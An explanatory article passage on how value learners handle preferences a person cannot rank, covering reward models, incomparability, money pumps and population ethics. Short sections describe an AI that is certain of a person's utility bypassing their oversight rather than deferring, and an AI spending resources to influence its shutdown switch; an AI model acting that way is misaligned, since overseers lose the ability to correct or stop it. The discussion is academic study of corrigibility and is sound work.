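| Average position | t₄ above r₃ | r₃ above t₄ | every linear extension counts equally |
| Armstrong, first 2019 rule | t₄ above r₃ | r₃ above t₄ | equal steps; equal group averages |
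| Armstrong, later rule | tie | tie | equal chain lengths; equal group averages |
| Holmes | depends on the offset | unchanged for a given offset | strengths of preference; one offset |
| Nishimura and Ok | tie | tie | every menu counts equally |
| Cautious completion | depends on the views and yardstick | unchanged for the same views and yardstick | a set of views; a yardstick; pessimism |

A rule that responds to near-copies is a poor choice for a learner that generates its own list of outcomes, because a change in how the learner describes the world could change what it does. Holmes's method avoids this and expresses the missing information as offsets, which the designer can ask the person about. However, the person has to report how strong their preferences are. If they still cannot compare the two groups, the designer has to choose the offset.

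## What do value learners do with options a person cannot rank?

A learner that fits a reward model to a person's comparisons completes the ranking without an explicit rule, because the model gives every outcome a number. Details of the training determine where it places options the person cannot rank. Other learners leave those options unranked, either by storing several utility functions or by letting the person report that two options are incomparable.

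### How a reward model fills the gaps

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome x a reward R(x) and assumes that a person who has to choose between x and y picks x with probability

P(x ≻ y) = exp(R(x)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y)))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the formula as an assumption because it requires one hidden reward function behind all the choices. The formula cannot represent two outcomes as incomparable.

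Suppose a learner asks about two teaching posts and two research posts, 20 times for each pair. The person picks t₂ over t₁ 18 times and r₂ over r₁ 15 times. Nobody asks the person to compare teaching with research, so the graph of comparisons has two unconnected parts:

```
t₂         r₂
|  18:2    |  15:5
t₁         r₁
```

The best fit makes R(t₂) − R(t₁) equal to ln 9, or about 2.20, and R(r₂) − R(r₁) equal to ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding any number k to both research rewards leaves these differences unchanged, so every k fits the data equally well. This k is the offset that Holmes's method leaves open. Varying k can produce five of the six linear extensions. The sixth, which puts r₂ above both teaching posts and r₁ below both, is impossible because the research rewards are closer together than the teaching rewards.

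A regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme fits, can set k. A common one is proportional to the sum of the squared rewards and amounts to a prior belief that rewards are close to zero. Since the data do not depend on k, the penalty alone determines it, and the penalty is smallest when the rewards in each group add up to zero. If the penalty is weak, the teaching posts t₂ and t₁ get about 1.10 and −1.10, and the research posts r₂ and r₁ get about 0.55 and −0.55, so the order is t₂, r₂, r₁, t₁. The penalty therefore has the same effect as Armstrong's assumption of equal group averages, although the designer may never have considered that assumption. t₂ comes first only because the person answered more consistently about teaching posts.

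Without a penalty, the result can depend on where training starts. If the learner stores a separate reward for each post, plain gradient descent raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount for each comparison. The total for each group therefore never changes, so the starting values, which are usually random, set the offset.

In practice, a reward model calculates rewards from features of the outcomes. Suppose the formula is w times the salary, plus v if the post is in teaching. Each recorded comparison is between two posts of the same kind, so v cancels out and the data can't determine it. A penalty on large weights then sets v to zero, and the model ranks all four posts by salary. This may be a reasonable guess, but the person never said that the kind of work doesn't matter. A neural network fills such gaps in a similar way, using features that nobody has listed. *From Approximation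 to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that preference data leave rewards underdetermined outside the cases they cover.

When people rate a language model's answers, they usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own group of answers. The offsets between prompts are harmless, because the model never chooses between answers to different prompts. But the answers to a single prompt can also fall into unconnected groups, and the offset between those groups affects which answers training encourages.

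### What happens to undecided pairs

Comparing options from different groups would connect the groups, but the person may be unable to make the comparison. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) write in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that a common response is to attribute this to the person's irrationality and discard the pair.

Suppose that, among the three original jobs, the person picks job b over job a in 18 of 20 choices and says that c is incomparable with both. If the learner discards the undecided pairs and uses a weak penalty, the scores are −1.10 for a, 0 for c and 1.10 for b. The completion ranks the jobs b, c, a from best to worst, and the model predicts that the person would pick b over c, and c over a, 75% of the time each.

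Now suppose the person must always answer, and picks c in 10 of 20 choices against each of the other jobs. The best fit gives a, c and b the rewards −0.58, 0 and 0.58. The completion is again b, c, a, but the predicted chance of picking b over a has fallen to 76%, although the person picked b 90% of the time. The forced answers therefore also make the learner underestimate a preference that the person really had.

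Discarding comparisons can remove much of a dataset. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions by a fixed rule. If the context contains the answer, the criteria are, in order, whether a response attempts an answer, whether the context supports it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the comparison, so the order is lexicographic. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a strict preference, and the dataset leaves out the rest as ties. Unlike a gap in the preferences, a tie could have taught the model to give two responses the same reward. Without it, the model can rank the two either way.

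Some datasets now use language models instead of people as raters, and these models also tend to fill gaps in preferences. Suppose we know only that a person likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tiramisu. This does not tell us whether they would prefer pizza with tiramisu or sushi with burgers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models almost never gave the correct answer to such questions, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. They tended to choose lexicographically, which here would favour the bundle with pizza. Describing the preferences in ordinary language instead of symbols made no difference. A dataset labelled by such models could look complete because the raters had all used the same default.

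### Why forced choices look like noise

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study what forced choices do to an AI that must decide when to let a person overrule it. They use an assistance game, in which the AI tries to maximise the person's utility without knowing what it is. They model this as a signalling game, where a player with private information sends a message to one without it:

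1. Chance determines the person's utility function and the errors they will make.
2. The person sends a message, which consists of their choices between various options.
3. The AI uses the message to update its beliefs about the utility function, and finds an act x that might improve on the status quo o.
4. The AI carries out x, does nothing, or defers to the person. If it defers, the person either allows x or switches the AI off, which leaves o in place.

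The AI's payoff is the utility that the person gets from the result.

Suppose o is worth 0 and the person would choose correctly 90% of the time. If the AI knows that x is worth 1, acting gives 1 and deferring gives 0.9. If the AI considers x equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, acting and doing nothing both give 0 on average, while deferring gives 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Benavoli and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An AI that is certain about the person's utility never does best by deferring to someone who makes errors. An uncertain AI always does at least as well by deferring if the person makes no errors. If the AI is uncertain and the person makes errors, the best action depends on the size of both. They also simulated 1,000 games with 30 noisy choices in each message. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while versions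 that kept a probability distribution sometimes did.

An AI has less reason to defer to a person who seems to make errors, and people can seem to make errors when they are forced to choose between options they cannot rank. Suppose a person has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and x is better than y on one but worse on the other. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to choose anyway maximises wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, with a new weight w drawn each time from a beta distribution with mean t and strength s. A larger s means the weights vary less.

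Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which x beats y on the two utility functions. The person picks x if Δ₂ + w(Δ₁ − Δ₂) is positive. When s is large, this quantity is approximately normal, with mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|, where τ² = t(1 − t)/s. Therefore

P(x ≻ y) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value.

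With t = 0.55 and s = 25, a person who finds x better by 1 on u₁ and worse by 1 on u₂ picks x about 69% of the time. If x is better by 1 on u₁ and by 0.5 on u₂, the person almost always picks it. A learner that assumes a single utility function would treat the reversals in the first case as mistakes, even though the person made no mistakes.

The lemma covers two utility functions and one way of resolving conflicts between them. Benavoli and colleagues say that other mechanisms have the same effect, but not all do. For example, a person who always settles such conflicts by salary would never reverse a choice, so their forced answers would look like complete preferences. Noise can also come from pooling several raters with different preferences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater in such a dataset.

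*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two AI responses and later compared them again. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better, but the gap could easily be due to chance. By comparison, a person who picks x 69% of the time would repeat their choice in about 57% of cases. Incomparability could produce figures like these, but so could inattention, near-ties and changes of mind, and the study does not separate these explanations.

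The argument about supervision also applies only when the AI is certain about the person's utility. In that case, forced choices guarantee that the AI will bypass the person. An uncertain AI may still defer to someone whose choices look noisy. Benavoli and colleagues claim that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start because they force choices, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

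### Recovering two utilities from choices

One solution is to let the person keep more than one option. From a menu A, the person keeps the set C of options that are best on at least one of their utility functions. If they keep only x from {x, y}, then x is better on every function, and if they keep both, the functions disagree about which is better.

The learner then looks for utility functions that fit all these choices. For d functions and a single menu, the likelihood is

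∏ (1 − ∏ᵢ I[uᵢ(o) > uᵢ(v)] − ∏ᵢ I[uᵢ(v) > uᵢ(o)]) × ∏ ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ I[uᵢ(v) > uᵢ(o)]).

Here I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and i runs from 1 to d. The product before the × sign covers every pair o and v in C, and is 1 only if neither option in any pair is better than the other on all the functions. The product after the sign covers each rejected option v, and is 1 only if, on every function, some o in C is at least as good as v. To allow for errors, the learner can replace each I with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in utility.

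The formula matches the person's rule exactly for pairs, but it is looser for larger menus. Suppose three options have utilities (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The person rejects (4, 4) because it is not the best on either utility function. The formula would give the same likelihood if the person had kept (4, 4).

Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate the method on options described by a single number between 1 and 9. They set two hidden utility curves and use them to generate 100 choices among 60 options. For example, option 6.8 has utilities 9.47 and 3.05, which are both higher than option 2.8's 7.25 and 1.79, so the simulated person picks 6.8. Option 5.2 has utilities 9.1 and 8.88, so it is worse than 6.8 on the first curve but better on the second, and the person keeps both. The learner starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and updates it on the choices.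 Its estimates reproduce the two hidden curves, up to increasing transformations that leave the choices unchanged.

The simulated person followed the rule that the learner assumed, and the learner knew that there were two utilities, so this illustration does not establish how many choices a real person would have to make. The method also does not select a completion. We can stretch either curve without changing any choice, so the data do not determine how much of one utility is worth giving up for the other.

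Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting people report incomparability restores part of the case for deferring. If the person makes no errors, deferring is never worse on both utilities than another action, whether or not the AI is certain. But this does not mean the AI has to defer. Suppose x and o are incomparable, and the person would keep o. Carrying out x is then better than deferring on one utility and worse on the other, so the AI needs another rule to decide whether to ask first.

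### Incomparability as a fourth answer

Drago, Mussi and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model so that a person can call x better, y better, the two equal, or the two incomparable. The model assumes that each option has a utility on each of several objectives, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which x beats y. Each answer gets a score:

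| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| x is better | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| y is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters α and β set how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict.

With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.7, the person calls x better 88% of the time when it is better by 3 on both objectives. When x is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other, they call the options incomparable 84% of the time. A standard reward model would have to treat the second pair as a tie or discard it.

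Drago and colleagues also work out what the learner can infer from these answers. With enough varied comparisons, it can identify the sum of the objectives. If there are two objectives, it can also identify each one, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can predict the same answers.

A learner that needs a complete ranking might therefore rank options by the sum. But the evidence for the sum can be thin for pairs the person usually calls incomparable. In the model, the ratio of "x is better" to "y is better" answers is exp(δ₁ + δ₂). Suppose x is better by 4 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other. The person then calls the pair incomparable 89% of the time, x better 4.6% of the time and y better 1.7% of the time. The evidence for ranking x higher comes from the few occasions when the person states a preference,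 and those answers may be slips.

Fitting the model is also harder than fitting a standard reward model. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles clear preferences, ties and conflicts sensibly has a convex loss function. Training can therefore stop at a fit that is better than nearby fits but not the best. They give a method for finding the best fit with two objectives and leave three as an open problem. The designer must specify the number of objectives. The only demonstration is in a simulated grid world.

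### Learners that accept partial rankings

An earlier paper, *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, assumes that the learner already has a partial preorder over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The paper represents this preorder with a set of utility functions, called a multi-utility representation. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a larger one is easy to construct. The method divides the trajectories into as few chains as possible. For each chain, it builds a linear extension that puts each member of the chain above everything incomparable with it.

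The seven posts form two chains, so two linear extensions are enough to represent the person's preferences. One ranks every teaching post above every research post, and the other does the reverse. Numbering positions from the bottom gives t₄ the values (7, 4) and r₃ the values (3, 7). Neither post is higher on both, so they remain unranked relative to each other.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli count one policy, or rule for acting, as at least as good as another only if it has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that respects the person's ranking. Equivalently, in every linear extension of that ranking and for every k, the first policy must be at least as likely as the second to produce one of the top k trajectories. A ranking of n trajectories can have up to n! linear extensions, and Drago, Mussi and Metelli conjecture that the test is computationally hard.

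There is a faster way. The top trajectories in a linear extension always form a set that contains every trajectory better than any of its members, and every set of this kind is the top of some linear extension. The learner therefore only needs to check whether the supposedly better policy is less likely than the other to produce a trajectory in any such set. This is an example of the closure problem, which minimum-cut algorithms solve in polynomial time.

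For the three jobs, the sets to check are {b}, {c}, {b, c} and {a, b}. An even chance of b or c passes against an even chance of a or c. It fails against getting a for sure, because it lands in {a, b} only half the time, while a for sure always does. It should fail, since the person has not ranked c above a.

A more serious obstacle is that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Standard reinforcement learning also requires rewards that add up step by step, and some rankings of whole trajectories don't fit that form. The paper picks the utilities that come closest to such a sum and bounds the resulting loss, so mathematical convenience helps determine how much better one trajectory is than another. The paper has no experiments and leaves learning the ranking to future work.

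Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, accept partial rankings too, but fit a single reward function to them. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, turns several kinds of feedback into partial orders. For example, it ranks a demonstration of good behaviour above everything the agent has done so far, and a demonstration of bad behaviour below it. For each outcome x in a partial order, the model includes the probability of choosing x from a set containing x and everything worse:

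exp(βR(x)) / (exp(βR(x)) + the sum of exp(βR(y)) over every y worse than x),

where β measures how reliable the feedback is. In the job ranking, the factor for b compares it with a, and the factors for a and c are always 1. The feedback therefore has no effect on R(c), and the rest of the training determines it. LEOPARD includes a smoothing term that discourages rapid changes in reward, so the position of c may depend on which other outcomes resemble it.

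The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these factors, plus the smoothing term. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is at most ε, the reward for a better outcome exceeds the reward for a worse one by more than −ln(e^ε − 1)/β. For ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, this bound is zero, so the reward function never contradicts the feedback and therefore gives a completion of it.

When feedback is contradictory, with one report putting x above y and another putting y above x, the loss is at least 2 ln 2. Without smoothing, the learner can get the loss below ln 2 exactly when the strict comparisons contain no cycle, which is Suzumura's condition again. But a low loss guarantees only that the learned ranking is some completion of the person's preferences. In the job ranking, for example, every value of R(c) gives the same loss before smoothing.

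Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and controlling a four-legged robot. On all four, it beat two other methods of combining preferences with demonstrations. These results show that LEOPARD deals well with missing data. However, a program generated all the feedback from one hidden reward function, so every pair had a correct ranking, and the tests did not cover pairs for which there was no preference.

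### How many questions a learner has to ask

If the gaps are missing data, the learner can ask about them. Picking one of the 35 linear extensions of the seven posts takes at least six yes-or-no questions. If the person can also answer "equally good", there are 129 possible completions. Four questions with three possible answers each can distinguish at most 81 completions, so the learner needs at least five.

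These figures are for a learner that needs the whole ranking. If all seven posts are available and the person will accept only one, the learner just has to ask whether t₄ is better than r₃. It can ask about other pairs when a decision depends on them.

A learner needs to ask more questions when a person's answers are unreliable. Suppose each answer matches the person's real preference with a fixed probability, independently of the others. A person who is right 80% of the time will repeat an answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which is the rate *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports. Their answer to an evenly balanced question provides about 0.28 bits of information, compared with one bit from a fully reliable answer. Identifying one of 35 equally likely orders takes about 5.1 bits, so the learner would need around 18 questions instead of six. This estimate is rough because people are likely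 to be more reliable about some pairs than others.

If the preference itself is missing, further questions may not help. The person may make up an answer and repeat it later because they remember it or have come to believe it. Consistent answers therefore do not prove that the preference existed before the learner asked.

One such answer can settle many comparisons. If the person says that the worst-paid research post, r₁, is better than the best-paid teaching post, t₄, transitivity puts every research post above every teaching post, which settles all 12 missing comparisons. If the learner instead asks about t₄ and r₃ and the person picks r₃, the answer settles only four. A learner that chooses questions by how much information they provide should therefore check how much of the ranking depends on each answer, especially if the person hesitated.

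The learner can reduce this risk by offering "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers. It can check either answer with the small-improvement test. It can also ask about the same posts in a different order on another day. If the answers depend on the order, the questions are probably shaping them.

### What warrants a particular completion

A learner can always specify a completion of a finite ranking, but it also needs a reason to choose that completion over the others. The person's reports justify a comparison if the person made it or if it follows by transitivity from comparisons they made. The reports cannot justify any other comparison, because some completion consistent with them reverses it.

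A designer can use this to test a reward model. In the example with four posts, adding 3 to both research rewards leaves the fit unchanged but moves r₂ from below t₂ to above it. The data therefore do not support the model's ranking of r₂ and t₂, however large the difference in reward. Every such shift preserves the preference for t₂ over t₁. Training several models from different starting points is a weaker test, because the models may share a regulariser or generalise in the same way, and so agree about a pair without evidence.

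Comparisons that go beyond a person's reports can still have some support from other sources. If salary predicts what similar people choose, ranking posts by salary is a reasonable guess about a preference the learner has not observed. If the person has no preference, they could still agree to a rule for such cases, such as choosing the cheaper option. The rule would then justify the choice, but the learner should record that the choice came from the rule, so that later training does not treat it as the person's preference.

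## Should a value learner complete preferences at all?

A learner with no good reason to choose one completion over another could leave the gaps in place. The main objection is that an agent with gaps can make a series of swaps, each acceptable to it, and end up with an outcome it likes less than the one it started with. But filling the gaps has a drawback too, because a gap may accurately reflect what the person values.

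### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Mr Jones, whose preferences over three properties formed a cycle, fell victim to one. Preferences with gaps need not contain a cycle, but the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for them in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on money pumps. With the three jobs, it works like this:

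1. The agent has b, the better-paid teaching post, and can swap it for c, the research post. It cannot rank the two, so its preferences allow the swap.
2. The agent now has c and can swap it for a, the worse-paid teaching post. It cannot rank these two either, so its preferences allow this swap as well.

The agent ends up with a when it could have kept b, even if it knew about both offers from the start. If it then pays a fee to swap a for b, it has b again but less money.

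In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this pump does not force the agent to lose. Mr Jones prefers each new property to the one he has, so refusing a swap would go against his preferences, but the agent with gaps can refuse either swap without going against any of its own. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can keep b or swap it for c, but after swapping it will refuse a. It still has no preference between c and either teaching post.

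Thornley shows that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down x to choose between y and z later. It does this only if at least one of them is not worse than x. If y is worse than x, the rule requires the agent to choose z. This would go against its preferences only if z were worse than y. But then z would also be worse than x, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned x down.

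The rule makes choices depend on the past. An agent that gave up b for c must refuse a, while an agent that had c all along may accept a, although both are choosing between a and c. Anyone who thinks that a rational choice depends only on the options still available will reject the rule. The requirement seems mild for a value learner, which only has to keep a record of what it has given up on the person's behalf.

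Other arguments for expected utility depend on the argument for completeness. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

### Gains from committing in advance

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences also miss gains. Their agent accepts a swap only if it strictly prefers what it would get, so it refuses to swap b for c and avoids the pump above.

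Suppose, however, that the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, it can swap a for c. In the other, it can swap c for b. It refuses both swaps, so it ends up with a or c with equal probability. If it had committed in advance to accepting both, it would have had the same chance of c, but b, which it prefers, would have replaced a. The agent's own incomplete preferences therefore favor the commitment, and keeping it means acting on a complete ranking that puts b over c and c over a.

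If the situations are not equally likely, the agent can randomise. Suppose it has a 20% chance of starting with a and an 80% chance of starting with c. It commits to the ranking b, c, a with 25% probability and to c, b, a otherwise. It then always swaps a for c, and swaps c for b with 25% probability. The probability of c stays at 80%, and the remaining 20% moves from a to b.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents have an incentive to complete their preferences whenever they prefer one outcome to another but rank neither against a third. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. If the pattern never occurs, we can treat every unranked pair as a tie, and a utility function represents the resulting preferences when the set of outcomes is finite.

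But the agent in this argument loses because it considers one swap at a time. With equally likely situations, it has four possible plans:

| Swap a for c? | Swap c for b? | Possible results | Ranking without ties that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | a or c | none |
| no | yes | a or b | b, a, c |
| yes | yes | c or b | b, c, a |
| yes | no | c | c, b, a |

Refusing both swaps is worse than accepting both. None of the other three plans is worse than any alternative. An agent that compares whole plans before it starts can therefore rule out refusing both swaps without adding a preference between c and either teaching post.

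When the chances are 20% and 80%, no other single plan is better than refusing both swaps, but the randomised plan is. The agent has to count randomised plans among its options to see the problem.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen generalises this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when they leave it free to choose, it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent takes the still-available plans that its preferences allow and excludes any that were strictly worse than another plan at an earlier stage. In the money pump, this excludes ending up with a, because keeping b was an option at the start.

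The theorems do not require transitive preferences. They require only Suzumura's condition that no cycle contains a strict preference, and they cover several ways of planning:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable under certainty. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that works backwards from its own predicted choices does not need that condition.
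- An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is invulnerable by construction.

So incomplete preferences do not by themselves lead to losses. But an agent that follows Petersen's rule might still behave as if its preferences were complete. In the table above, each of the three plans it could choose fits a complete ranking.

Wentworth makes this objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He says the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts like an agent with whatever complete preferences fit that plan. Petersen replies that what an agent chooses differs from what its preferences allow. An agent with incomplete preferences choosing from {a, b, c} might take c today and b in a separate choice tomorrow. An agent that strictly preferred c to b would not do this. An agent that considered them tied might, but it would then have to prefer c to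 a, which the agent with incomplete preferences does not.

Gaps can still close in practice when options appear unexpectedly. Suppose the agent turns down b for c and is then unexpectedly allowed to swap c for a. The rule makes it keep c, as if it preferred c to a. Petersen proves that this effect is limited when the agent's choices, rather than chance, determine what happens next. No gaps close unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much of the ranking the agent can complete.

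The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that people can shut down. An AI with no preference between being shut down sooner or later would have no reason to interfere with the off switch. Wentworth argues that a designer should therefore care about the preferences an AI's behaviour reveals, especially whether it ever spends resources to influence the switch. Gaps alone don't rule out such spending. If c and b are incomparable, c may also be incomparable with b minus €1, so the AI's preferences allow it to pay €1 to swap c for b. Petersen agrees that Thornley's proposal needs further rules.

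The dispute depends largely on two questions. The first is whether the agent can plan ahead and remember what it has turned down. If it can, the money pump gives it no reason to complete its preferences. If it can't, a designer or a training process that rewards good results may complete them for it. An agent with incomplete preferences also has no clear reason to resist, because filling a gap leads only to choices its preferences already allowed. The second question is whether the designer cares about the agent's initial preferences or only its behaviour, since a single run of behaviour may look the same whether or not the preferences have been completed.

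These arguments are also limited because they concern how a value learner should act, not what the person values. A learner can follow a consistent plan while recording that the person has no preference between teaching and research. The arguments do not favour any particular completion either, since three different rankings avoid the loss.

### Parity and commitment

A utility function that completes a ranking determines which gambles the learner will take, as well as how it breaks deadlocks. If the learner assigns 0 to a, 1 to b and 2 to c, it will give up a certain b for a 51% chance of c and a 49% chance of a, because the gamble has an expected utility of 1.02. The person never said that research was worth that risk. A rule that merely picked c whenever b and c were the best options would not commit the learner to this gamble.

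Chang, who suggested the money pump, also has an influential account of what gaps are. She holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides the first being better, the second being better, and the two being equally good. Options on a par are, roughly, very different but in the same overall range of value. A preorder doesn't distinguish them from options that cannot be compared, because in both cases neither option is at least as good as the other. But Chang considers options on a par comparable and thinks a person can choose between them rationally.

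On this view, a person chooses by committing to an option, and the commitment gives them a new reason to favour it. Someone who commits to research makes it the better career for them. If they drift into research without committing to it, teaching is still on a par with it. A machine can't supply the new reason by predicting that the person would commit to research, because the reason comes from the commitment itself. It should therefore hand such choices back to the person.

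*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a 2024 chapter by Chang that applies this view to AI. Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but criticises Chang for not saying which AI systems she means or what goes wrong when they cannot recognise hard choices. People have long used ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices either.

Some other philosophers think gaps reflect ignorance: one option is always better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others think gaps arise because words like "better" are vague. These explanations can fit the same recorded preferences but suggest different responses. If the person is ignorant of a fact, the learner should look for more information. If the gap comes from vagueness, a stipulation may be enough, but if Chang is right, only the person can settle it.

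Even if Chang is wrong that commitments create reasons, the person has to live with the job, which is a good reason to let them choose it. This reason is weaker when the choice is trivial or mainly affects other people.

### Recognising hard choices

A learner can hand back a hard choice only if it recognises that the choice is hard. Many systems with several objectives compute the Pareto front, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. Wang points out that choices between options on the front can also be easy. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both on the front if the cake scores higher on enjoyment, but nobody finds that choice hard.

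Wang suggests giving the AI several reward models, each with slightly different weights for the objectives. If all the models favour the same option, the AI prefers it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Suppose the models put a weight of between 0.4 and 0.6 on salary and the rest on leave:

| First job (salary, leave) | Second job (salary, leave) | First job's score | Second job's score | Verdict |
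|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (1, 2) | 4.2 to 5.8 | 1.4 to 1.6 | first job is better |
| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 4.4 to 5.6 | 4.4 to 5.6 | hard choice |

In each row, neither job scores higher on both criteria, so a Pareto comparison would leave both pairs unranked. The models rank the second pair differently because a weight of 0.4 puts the job with more leave first, while a weight of 0.6 puts the job with more salary first. They still rank it differently when the first job's salary is raised from 8 to 8.1, so the pair also passes the small-improvement test.

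Wang does not test the idea, and the result depends on the range of weights. If the weights ran from 0.55 to 0.6, all the models would favour the first job in both rows. The designer therefore has to find out which trade-offs the person considers reasonable, for example by learning a set of utilities, as discussed earlier.

Wang doubts that a learner could get this information by offering people "incommensurable" as an answer, because few people can distinguish it from uncertainty or indifference. Relying on experts who can tell them apart would make the data less representative. This is a good reason not to take a single answer at face value, but people can answer the small-improvement test without knowing the concept of incommensurability.

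### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that utility functions assume people can always weigh their values against one another. One of their examples is a person who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may understand both options well and still be unable to say which is better. A utility function assigns an exchange rate between freedom and security even if the person has none.

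Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately on each value, such as freedom or security.
2. **Commensurate.** Where possible, the person weighs these judgements against one another in a way that depends on the context. Some pairs may remain unranked.
3. **Decide.** The person chooses an action using the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

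A reward model combines the first two stages into one number. Keeping them separate would let a learner record that someone trades salary against leave when choosing a job but refuses to trade either against their children's safety.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that utility functions have advantages over a long list of comparisons, which takes up a lot of space and gives little guidance in new situations. They therefore accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. For broader systems, they suggest following standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. Wang replies that such standards can conflict in the same way. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, but may have to choose between them, and neither standard settles that choice.

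These objections are strongest when the learner's only information is a set of choices. They do not show that every trade-off is arbitrary, since the learner has some evidence for an exchange rate if the person has accepted similar trade-offs before.

### When principles conflict

Some of the gaps that a designer might want to fill come from principles that cannot all be true. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses several impossibility theorems from this field, including one by Gustaf Arrhenius that combines four principles:

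- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If a group is well off, there is some larger, worse-off group such that giving everyone in both groups the same welfare, at a chosen level in between, is at least as good.
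- **Egalitarian dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, an equal one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the other is better.

To see the conflict, let P be a population of 1,000 people with welfare 100 that satisfies the quality principle, and count 1, 2 and 3 as very low welfare levels. We can compare P with three other populations:

- P⁺ raises the welfare of those 1,000 people to 101 and adds a very large group with welfare 1. By dominance addition, P⁺ ≽ P.
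- Q has as many people as P⁺, all with welfare 2. If the added group is the right size, inequality aversion gives Q ≽ P⁺.
- R has as many people as Q, all with welfare 3. By egalitarian dominance, R ≻ Q.

But the quality principle gives P ≽ R, so we have the cycle P ≽ R ≻ Q ≽ P⁺ ≽ P. It contains a strict preference, so by Suzumura's condition these judgements have no completion.

Eckersley responds by letting the objective leave some pairs unranked. He proves that leaving a single pair unranked is never enough. If we drop only the comparison of P with R, the other three comparisons still imply R ≻ P by transitivity, which contradicts the quality principle. We can avoid the contradiction by also dropping the comparison of Q with P⁺.

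The resulting partial order has completions, but each violates at least one of the four principles. A designer who completes it therefore takes a side in an unresolved moral dispute. Leaving the pairs unranked avoids this, but the system then no longer fully follows two of the principles.

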